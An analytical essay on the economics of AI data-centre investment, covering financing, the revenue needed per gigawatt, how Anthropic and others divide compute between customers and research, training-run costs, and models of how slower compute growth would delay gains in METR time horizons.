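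Weaker borrowers account for perhaps a fifth of the spending. Oracle, SpaceX and CoreWeave planned to invest a total of about $195 billion in their latest budgets, compared with about $730 billion for the four largest hyperscalers. If expensive finance made those three halve their plans, total investment would fall by about 10%, or possibly less, because stronger companies short of capacity would buy some of the chips. Morningstar analysts quoted in Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, IREN, NBIS Fall Premarket* also expect the hyperscalers' own borrowing to make it harder for neoclouds to get finance. Higher borrowing costs may therefore affect who owns the data centres more than how many are built.

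### What a gigawatt must earn

Lenders and shareholders will keep supplying money only if data centres earn enough. Under the instalment formula, a $49 billion site with one gigawatt of capacity must produce at least $11.3 billion a year to recover its cost over six years and earn a 10% return. About $8.2 billion of that covers write-offs and the rest is the return. Electricity adds $0.7 billion, so the site needs revenue of about $12 billion a year, plus enough to cover staff, repairs and tax.

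| Assumptions | Revenue needed per gigawatt each year |
|---|---|
| Everything lasts 6 years, 5% return | $10.4bn |
| Everything lasts 6 years, 10% return | $12.0bn |
| Everything lasts 6 years, 16% return | $14.0bn |
| Chips last 6 years and the rest 25 years, 10% return | $9.9bn |
| Chips last 4 years and the rest 25 years, 10% return | $12.6bn |

CoreWeave is a useful comparison because renting out AI chips is almost its whole business. Jim Chanos, an investor who profits if its shares fall, calculated that its annual revenue was $9.2 billion per gigawatt of active power. CoreWeave's own forecast gives a similar figure. It expects annualised revenue of $20 billion to $21 billion by the end of 2026 from a little over 1.85 gigawatts, or about $11 billion per gigawatt.

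That would be close to enough for a new site, and CoreWeave's existing sites should need less because many of their chips are older. A $35 billion site with Nvidia's GB200 would need only $8.7 billion a year on the same terms. Chanos nevertheless put CoreWeave's pre-tax return on invested capital at only 2% to 3%. The high interest bill can't explain this, because that measure excludes interest. Part of the reason may be that CoreWeave pays for capacity and staff some months before the revenue arrives.

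Morgan Stanley is far more optimistic, estimating returns of 25% to 50% on new capacity. For companies that rent out chips, it expects 60% to 70% of the additional revenue to become operating profit. If write-offs and power for a gigawatt cost $8.9 billion a year and account for the other 30% to 40% of revenue, the gigawatt must bring in $22 billion to $30 billion a year. Writing off the building over 25 years would lower that to $17 billion to $22 billion, still well above what CoreWeave earns.

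Newer chips could close some of the gap. A Vera Rubin site can produce at least twice as many tokens as a GB300 site with the same power, so it would earn at least twice as much if the price per token stayed the same. But the price will probably fall once every builder installs the same chips, and revenue per gigawatt will then rise only if customers buy enough additional tokens.

### What AI earns now

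Anthropic provides the clearest figures for a company that earns nearly all its money from AI models. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's report on the company's securities filing, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, which could pay for between five and six gigawatts of computing at $12 billion per gigawatt if the company spent nothing on anything else.

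In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed future spending commitments of about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the current rate, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Paid evenly over ten years, they would come to about $90 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue would reach that level within nine months even if growth slowed from 47% a quarter to 10%, though it would also have to cover salaries and other costs. If growth stopped, Anthropic could not meet the commitments. It attributed a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts, so higher compute prices are already reducing the profits of one of the largest buyers.

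Adding Anthropic's revenue to that of the cloud companies would count some money twice, because Anthropic passes much of its revenue on to them. The three largest clouds, Amazon's AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud, had combined revenue of $110 billion in the third quarter, or $440 billion at a yearly rate. That yearly rate is about $157 billion higher than a year earlier, though some of the increase comes from cloud services unrelated to AI.

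Revenue seems to have kept up with data-centre spending so far. The AI sites that opened worldwide in 2025 cost around $650 billion, judging by Morgan Stanley's statement that the 2027 sites will cost almost three times as much. At the ratio in the example above ($12 billion of revenue for every $49 billion invested), the 2025 sites need to earn about $160 billion a year, which the growth of the three clouds roughly matches.

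The sites opening in 2027 will cost $1.88 trillion and need about $460 billion of revenue a year, slightly more than AWS, Azure and Google Cloud now bring in together. If all three kept growing at their latest rates for another year, they would add about $260 billion. Sites that open during 2027 won't earn a full year's revenue until 2028, which gives sales more time to catch up. The new sites will also serve other businesses, such as Meta's advertising, and some belong to other owners. Even so, for the investment to earn 10%, revenue will have to grow by much more in dollars than it did in 2026.

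### Enough capital, too little profit?

One argument that there is enough capital is that the largest companies owe little relative to the cash they generate. Amazon's net debt, including leases, was $157.7 billion at the end of September, less than its operating cash flow over the previous 12 months, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Amazon (Q3 Results)*. Meta's was $29.6 billion, less than it generates in a quarter, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Meta (Q3 Results)*. Microsoft expects positive free cash flow for the financial year to June 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*. Bond investors also kept lending during the autumn fall in technology shares, buying $67 billion of AI-related bonds in five deals after 29 October, by Goldman's count.

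The opposite case rests on revenue. The research firm Gartner estimates that data-centre operators will need $8.5 trillion to cover their costs through 2030, while businesses and consumers will spend only $3.6 trillion on AI, as The Daily Upside reports. Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to lose their independence because of the shortfall. The comparison probably overstates the shortfall for the industry as a whole. The costs may include the full price of sites that open near the end of the decade, even though most of those sites' revenue will arrive after 2030. Gartner's revenue figure may also leave out money that companies earn indirectly, for example when AI helps Meta sell more advertising. But indirect revenue would have to be very large to close a gap of $4.9 trillion, and neoclouds don't have advertising businesses that could earn it.

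The two cases are compatible. A company with large profits from search, software or retail can lose money on data centres for years without defaulting, so its lenders may be safe even if its shareholders are not. Shareholders have begun to object, and the combined value of the largest technology companies fell by almost $900 billion after their third-quarter results. The companies have also come to rely more on shareholders for money. Alphabet has planned to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta has created a class of non-voting shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. Meta also plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. These suppliers would be helping a customer pay for their products, and could lose both the sales and the money if returns disappoint.

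### When capex must slow

Capex can't keep growing as fast as it did in 2026, however willing investors are. The next table compares the four largest builders' spending with American output. It starts from their expected $730 billion in 2026 and assumes that output is about $32 trillion that year and grows by 5% a year, including inflation. Some of the money goes to other countries, so the last column shows scale, not a true share of output.

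| Yearly growth in capex | Capex in 2028 | Capex in 2030 | Compared with US output in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78%, as in 2026 | $2.3tn | $7.3tn | 19% |
| 38%, Morgan Stanley's May forecast for 2027 | $1.4tn | $2.6tn | 7% |
| 29%, the recent growth of operating cash flow | $1.2tn | $2.0tn | 5% |

In the first row, four companies would invest about as large a share of output in 2030 as all American businesses and households do now, housing included. Faster economic growth would not lower that share much. It would still be 16% if AI helped output grow by 10% a year.

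A lack of financing would stop that growth well before 2030. If the five hyperscalers' capex grew by 78% a year and their operating cash flow by 29%, they would need about $1.1 trillion from outside in 2028 alone, more than twice the debt that Morgan Stanley expects the whole industry to raise in 2027. Capex can only grow faster than cash flow for long if outside investors supply a growing share of it.

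Forecasters already expect a slowdown. Morgan Stanley expects AI investment, including leases, to grow by about 60% in 2027 but only 14% in 2028, when it would reach $1.81 trillion. Bank of America expects AI-related borrowing to fall by 23% in 2028. Spending would still be far above its 2026 level. Growth would have to slow even if every component cost the same as today, so a slowdown would not show that builders had become more sensitive to price.

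## How much of the spending goes into training models?

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by processing an enormous amount of it. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In post-training, the developer adapts the model to useful tasks, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Researchers measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26.

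Even a very large training run uses its chips for only a small part of their working life. Suppose a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 3 × 10^26 operations would need about 87,000 of these chips for 100 days, and renting them would cost about $420 million. Buying them at $40,000 each would cost about $3.5 billion. After the run, the chips can be used to serve users, test new ideas or train another model.

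### From an order to a finished model

If a data centre takes two years to build and construction starts in January 2027, it will open in January 2029. With three months of pretraining and another three of post-training and testing, its first model would appear in mid-2029. New chips also take time to deploy. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute on the forum LessWrong, expects most of the sites for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, a chip announced for 2027, to be finished only in 2029 (*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*).

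Developers can shorten the wait by reserving capacity early or renting what already exists. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. But in May 2026 it signed contracts to rent SpaceX's chips, with the capacity due to arrive that month and in June, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes.

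Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year, and that about $5 billion of this went on short-term compute, bought at short notice and at higher prices. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Higher rental prices for compute therefore affect a developer immediately, while the higher chip and memory prices of 2026 will mostly affect training runs in 2027 and later.

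### How developers divide their compute

Anthropic provides the best evidence, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. The table uses Tom's Hardware's figures, some of which are estimates based on those accounts.

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02bn (44%) | $2.38bn (27%) |
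| Free users, at most | $0.12bn (5%) | $0.64bn (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn (51%) | $5.93bn (66%) |
| Total | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the two periods, but only about 21 cents of each additional dollar it spent on compute went to serving paying customers. About 71 cents went to training, research and internal use.

That last category includes a lot of work that isn't training. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that Anthropic has more than 30,000 AI agents working on research and engineering at the same time. These agents run finished models, so their computing is inference even though it serves research. Anthropic also estimated that safety work took 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July.

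*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, compared with about 60% at Anthropic in 2025. Despite its falling share, OpenAI's research and development spending still rose in 2025 if its total compute spending grew by more than 50%.

The final training runs of released models are probably a small part of research compute. At the rent assumed above, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. If Anthropic had completed one run of 3 × 10^26 operations and five of 10^26 in the first half of 2026, the six runs would have cost about $1.1 billion. That would be 19% of what it spent on training, research and internal use, and 12% of its whole compute bill. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has said that experiments, AI-generated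 training data and reinforcement learning still need enormous amounts of compute, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

The share of hyperscalers' capex that supports training must be lower than Anthropic's, because their data centres also run ordinary cloud services, advertising and office software. If AI developers, including the hyperscalers' own labs, used half of the new capacity and divided it as Anthropic does, about 33 cents of each dollar of capex would support research and training of all kinds, including about 6 cents for final training runs.

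### The cost of training when customers are waiting

In a company's accounts, the cost of a training run is the rent on its chips. The opportunity cost is what those chips would have earned in their best other use. If there is enough paid demand to use every chip, the company pays the same rent whether it trains or serves users, but training means giving up the revenue from serving them. The full cost of the run is then the rent plus the profit that serving would have earned.

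In the first half of 2026, each dollar that Anthropic spent on compute for paying customers brought in about $6.80 of revenue, or about $5.50 after partner fees and marketing. At the lower rate, the chips for a $420 million training run could have earned $2.3 billion by serving customers instead. This rate is an average, and additional customers might pay less. If no more customers wanted Claude, Anthropic might still rent the chips to another developer, as SpaceX does, so the market rent is a reasonable lower limit on what they could have earned.

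How much the next customer would bring in depends on why demand is strong. If customers are queuing at the current price, each chip that moves from research to serving earns the full price. Once the queue is gone, the company must cut its price to sell more, and existing customers benefit from the cut too. With a price elasticity of e, the result is:

extra revenue per extra token = price × (1 − 1 ÷ e)

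Each extra token a company sells adds half its price to revenue if the elasticity of demand is 2, but only a tenth if it is 1.11, Demirer and colleagues' estimate for one seller. When demand is inelastic, selling more reduces total revenue, so a company with pricing power earns more by charging a high price for limited capacity and using its other chips for research. Revenue from inelastic demand can therefore fund training without taking chips away from it. Customers crowd out training when more of them arrive and the company keeps its price too low to clear the queue.

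Anthropic's accounts suggest that customers' payments did more to fund research than serving those customers did to displace it. Its compute spending fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, while the share of that spending used for training, research and internal use grew, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

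Anthropic also says that customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute. Gan infers that the company values using compute for research more than the revenue it could earn by using it to serve customers. This is plausible, since Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and calls itself "first and foremost a research lab". But keeping chips for research would also make sense if the customers it can't yet serve would pay much less than current ones. Gan notes that an elasticity close to one implies that the value of additional service falls very quickly.

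A slump in demand would at first make training cheaper, because nobody else would want the idle chips. Later, a developer would have less money to renew its contracts. Anthropic could postpone that problem because it had $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That would cover its compute bill for more than three years at the third-quarter rate, though its commitments are growing.

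### How much training maximises profit?

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a company that chooses how large a model to train, how much text to train it on and how many tokens to sell. The price it can charge is:

p = ω × f(q) − δ × t

Here p is the price of a token, t is the number of tokens sold and q is the model's quality. The constant ω measures how much customers value quality, and δ measures how quickly the price falls as the company sells more. Each customer needs some minimum quality, so a better model attracts new customers. The function f depends on how those minimums vary among customers. Hao and Merrill's default is f(q) = ln q, so each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price.

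Quality depends on the number of parameters, n (the model's internal numbers), and the number of training tokens, d, and the company has to increase both together. If a dollar buys E operations, training costs 6nd ÷ E and serving costs 2nt ÷ E, so:

profit = p × t − (6nd + 2nt) ÷ E

A larger model earns more per token but costs more to train and to serve. The company should keep increasing its training budget until another dollar spent on training would add only a dollar of revenue, net of serving costs.

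Hao and Merrill's main result is an upper limit on how fast the best training budget can grow. With their default f, the budget grows at most in proportion to E if algorithms don't change. If E grows 37% a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the limit is about 4.1-fold a year. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so they conclude that training is growing faster than profit justifies. But their limit applies to dollars, and the fivefold growth is in operations. If each dollar buys 37% more operations each year, spending grows about 3.7-fold a year, which is within the limit.

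The limit is also much looser than it needs to be. When serving costs are small compared with revenue, as they are at Anthropic, setting the derivative of profit to zero gives:

best training budget ≈ revenue × α ÷ ln q

The exponent α, about 0.3, describes how quality improves with size, so doubling both the model and its training text raises quality by about 23%. The price of compute affects the training budget only slightly, through its effect on quality. If the price rises, the company spends about the same amount and trains with proportionally less compute, so its demand for training compute has a price elasticity of about one. The budget can grow 3.7-fold a year only if revenue grows at least that fast, as Anthropic's did over the year to the first half of 2026.

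The result changes if customers value quality differently or if the company runs out of training text. The table shows the model's results for a 20% increase in the price of compute, again assuming small serving costs.

| Situation | Training compute | Training spending |
|---|---|---|
| Price rises in proportion to quality | −23% | −8% |
| Each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price | about −17% | about 0% |
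| No more training text is available | 0% | +20% |

In the last row, the company already uses all the text it has, and a larger model would not be better without more text. It therefore buys the same amount of compute at the higher price, so its demand is completely inelastic.

The economic model describes a monopoly that trains one AI model. If the company had competitors, a slightly better AI model might win many of their customers, which would justify a larger training run, but competition would also lower the price of tokens. The economic model also leaves out the experiments that seem to take up most research compute.

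### How large are the largest runs?

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3 cost $2.1 million to train and GPT-4 cost $41 million, as cited in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year and projected a $1 billion run by the start of 2027. Most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the compute a dollar could buy grew only 1.35-fold.

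The 2026 edition of the safety report raised the estimated growth rate to about fivefold for the most compute-intensive models. It put the cost of the largest current training runs at about $500 million and forecast a cost of between $1 billion and $10 billion for the next generation.

Kaplan's figures seem much smaller. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he wrote, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations. These include some that advanced the frontier, and many used far fewer operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the count includes post-training. At the rent assumed earlier, training each of these models cost less than $140 million.

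Both accounts can be true. The safety report uses outside estimates to track the largest training runs by any developer. Kaplan uses internal records to describe most of one company's models, and he counts small and large models equally. If a company released ten models, nine could be trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs while the tenth followed the fivefold trend. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, so other companies' models may need more compute.

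Kaplan's statement gives no upper limit for Anthropic's largest training run. Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Fable and its sister model Mythos could have used more than 10^26 operations. He used 3 × 10^26 as a possible figure for Fable 5 and guessed about 1.5 × 10^27 for Anthropic's next large model. The table adds costs at the same assumed rent. Anthropic gave the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) quotes.

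| Training run | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | below 10^26 | a few tens of millions of dollars |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | below 10^26 | below about $140m |
| Fable 5 (Nesov's assumption) | 3 × 10^26 | about $420m |
| Anthropic's next large model (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10^27 | about $2.1bn |

The last two rows are close to the safety report's $500 million and $1 billion to $10 billion, and they differ by a factor of five. They are only guesses, though, and Nesov had earlier expected the next run to be larger. Newer chips should also make that run cheaper than the table's estimate.

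A company's newest flagship model isn't always the one that took the most compute to train. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, according to the 2026 safety report. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's pretraining results changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and have improved considerably since GPT-5.3. These results measure how well a model predicts text. Better methods also improve them, so the recent improvement doesn't prove that the training runs were larger.

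One reason for the pause may be that developers were spending their compute on reinforcement learning. The blogger gleech inferred that they lacked the resources to expand both reinforcement learning and pretraining at the same time.

Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company said it wanted to improve its security and alignment work and did not cite the cost of compute. A $2.1 billion training run would be about 5% of Anthropic's yearly compute bill at its third-quarter rate. If compute became 50% more expensive, the run would cost about $1 billion more, and the yearly bill would rise by almost $20 billion. Higher prices are therefore more likely to limit how many experiments Anthropic can run and how many customers it can serve than to stop its largest training run.

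## How much would slower growth in compute slow AI progress?

If expensive compute means fewer experiments, better models will arrive later. Estimating the delay requires a measure of progress that has grown steadily enough to project. Forecasters often use the time horizon, devised by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled human would need.

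METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays specialists, mostly in software, to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent's chance of success is 50%. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. The human times reflect how long someone new to the project would take, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do everything an experienced employee does in two hours.

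The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). Developers' compute also grew exponentially over those years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which the growth in compute causes the growth in horizons.

### The proportional rule

Their first equation makes the time horizon, Y, depend on training compute and algorithms:

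Y = F(A × C)

Effective compute is A × C, where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and C is the number of operations used in training. If A doubles, a developer can train an equally good model with half as many operations.

The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

rate of increase of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and λ measures how much an increase in experiments speeds up progress. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, a fixed amount of experimental compute produces smaller and smaller percentage gains. Steady progress requires ever more experiments, and in the long run:

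growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

These are logarithmic growth rates, so halving the growth of something that increases fivefold a year leaves it increasing by the square root of five, or about 2.2-fold. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into one:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Since horizons and effective compute both grew at constant rates, γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, the growth rate of horizons is proportional to that of effective compute, so halving the growth rate of effective compute would halve that of horizons.

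Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β. With those values, ten times as much compute would make the horizon almost eight times as long. Larger training runs would multiply it by 2.8, and better algorithms discovered through more experiments would multiply it by another 2.7.

Steady growth in compute alongside steady improvement in algorithms doesn't prove that one causes the other. We would see the same trends if algorithms had improved at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to compute, and in that case slower compute growth would slow AI progress much less. The proportional rule therefore depends on the second equation, which is an assumption.

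The experiment tests only the first equation, using two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family have nearly the same algorithms but very different amounts of training compute, so if γ is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should produce a straight line. Whitfill and colleagues allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, and a single slope then explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points. This rose to 95% when they adjusted for Llama models of every size having trained on the same text.

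The line fits well over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, though Whitfill and colleagues inferred many of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them. The largest models also gained slightly less than the line predicts.

### A seven-year delay

To see what a slowdown might do, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030. They assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate and that a dollar would buy more operations each year, as it has in the past. In this projection, OpenAI's compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

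Under the proportional rule, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter to begin with, so more of its growth happens at the slower pace after compute slows.

The delays are longer if γ falls as models get larger, which the experiment weakly suggests. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive seven years late instead of two. Including researchers in the second equation makes the delays slightly shorter. If staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

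### Faster progress in 2026

A year later, time horizons were growing about twice as fast as the projection had assumed. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

METR also used internal data and interviews to study the pace of progress inside Anthropic. It estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the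 acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very uncertain about that estimate.

If that is right, the ratio of progress to compute growth isn't fixed, and a forecast based on the 2019–2025 ratio is out of date. Outsiders can't easily check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers go faster.

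A change in training methods could also explain the acceleration. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, improve two to three times as fast as other models. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, the year it introduced reasoning models, when coding agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps because it got the same benefit later.

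In that case the fast pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, argued that developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly only while it used a small part of their compute. The post predicted that horizon growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share. As of November, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, with no sign of a slowdown.

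Reinforcement learning also can't explain all of the acceleration in 2026, because OpenAI's pretraining results, which it measures before any reinforcement learning, have improved too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the models' error in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role at Anthropic in late 2025 (quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). New methods probably started the acceleration, and AI assistance has probably become more important since, but the published evidence can't separate their effects.

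### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

Even if AI does much of the research, someone has to test the ideas, and the tests need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this objection to METR's 80% estimate, using a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work by people and AI agents. Doubling labour alone makes progress 46% faster, while doubling both labour and compute makes it twice as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute, and that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once this extra compute is counted separately.

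Anthropic's accounts fit his argument, since its spending on compute for training, research and internal use grew almost fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. But the formula then gives compute too much credit, because it implies that five times as much research compute would double the speed of progress without any help from AI. Research compute also grew quickly in earlier years, when progress was steady, presumably because ideas were getting harder to find. To separate the effect of compute from that of AI's help, we would need to know how much more compute Anthropic used than it needed to maintain its old pace. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano also find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, as Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

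How far labour can make up for scarce compute depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. Greenblatt's formula sets it at one, so a company that lost half of its research compute could keep its old pace with 1.8 times as much labour. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, it would need 5.5 times as much, and no amount of labour could make up for losing more than 55% of its compute.

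Surveys and output figures indicate roughly what the weights in the formula are, but not the elasticity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its staff. If researchers considered these losses equally bad, and the elasticity is one, the weights are about 0.59 for compute and 0.41 for labour. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the weight on labour higher, at 0.67.

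The survey answers also imply that agents make research only about 23% faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred a much larger effect from the code that Anthropic's staff merged, which was eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and code is only part of research. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour without adding compute would still make progress only 46% faster.

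Agents need compute for their own work as well as for experiments. This matters for the proportional rule, as we can see by adding labour, L, to the equation for algorithms, with α as its weight:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]

Suppose agents do all the research. The amount of research they can do grows with the number of chips that run them and with the efficiency of their algorithms, so the growth of L is the growth of compute plus the growth of A. Solving for the growth of A gives:

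growth of A = (λ ÷ β) ÷ (1 − α × λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

With α at 0.67 and λ ÷ β at 0.95, algorithms improve at 2.6 times the growth rate of compute, compared with 0.95 times in the original model. Horizons would grow about 85% faster even if compute growth stayed the same, which is close to the acceleration METR measured. The match may be a coincidence, since METR found that agents at Anthropic mostly assist researchers rather than replace them.

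More importantly, progress is still proportional to compute growth. If AI research speeds itself up, progress can be much faster, but a given percentage cut in compute growth still slows it by the same percentage. This stops being true only if α × λ ÷ β reaches one. Progress would then keep accelerating even with a fixed stock of chips. This possibility is called a software-only singularity, and Whitfill and colleagues exclude it by assumption. The product is 0.64 on the estimates above, but it would be 0.95 if only labour mattered (α = 1), and the estimate of λ ÷ β is not precise enough to rule out a value above one.

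### From 27 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, roughly six times the 27 hours that the best public models have reached. Reaching it would take 2.6 more doublings, or 9.5 months at the current pace. If compute growth halves and the proportional rule holds, each doubling would take 7.2 months, and reaching a working month would take about 19 months.

The delay is shorter if algorithms improve independently of compute, because only the direct contribution of training compute then slows down. The size of that contribution depends on how much of the growth in effective compute comes from algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Compute in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so algorithms and compute would each supply roughly half of the growth. Whitfill and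 colleagues' own estimate of algorithmic improvement is 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% confidence interval is about 2-fold to 37-fold.

The current pace may imply a larger share for algorithms. If γ is still 0.45, effective compute must grow about 160-fold a year for horizons to grow tenfold. With fivefold growth in training compute, algorithms would have to improve 32-fold and supply two-thirds of the growth. That seems too fast, so γ may be higher for today's models than for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The table includes both possibilities.

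| If compute growth halves and... | Fall in horizon growth | Time from 27 to 167 hours | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proportional rule holds | 50% | 18.9 months | 9.5 months |
| The rule holds, but staff numbers keep growing | 45% | 17.2 months | 7.7 months |
| Algorithms are independent and supply half of the growth | 25% | 12.6 months | 3.2 months |
| Algorithms are independent and supply two-thirds | 17% | 11.4 months | 1.9 months |

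Over several years, the first two rows are probably closer to the truth, because research on algorithms uses so much compute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He also says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, which is compatible with the first two rows because algorithms can account for most of the gains and still depend on compute for their discovery. Over a few months, the last two rows may be more accurate, because developers can still apply ideas they have already tested.

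The current time horizon, from which forecasts start, is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. At the current pace, an error that large would move the date of a one-month horizon by about four months.

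Horizons are also much shorter in ordinary work. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon on those tasks was probably no more than about three hours. Naam estimates that they succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Reaching 167 hours from there would require 9.3 doublings, which would take 33 months at METR's pace and 67 months if compute growth halved. The same slowdown would then cause a delay of almost three years instead of nine months. The delay could be longer, because Naam finds that horizons at OpenAI are growing more slowly than METR's trend.

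Models' judgement may improve even more slowly. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

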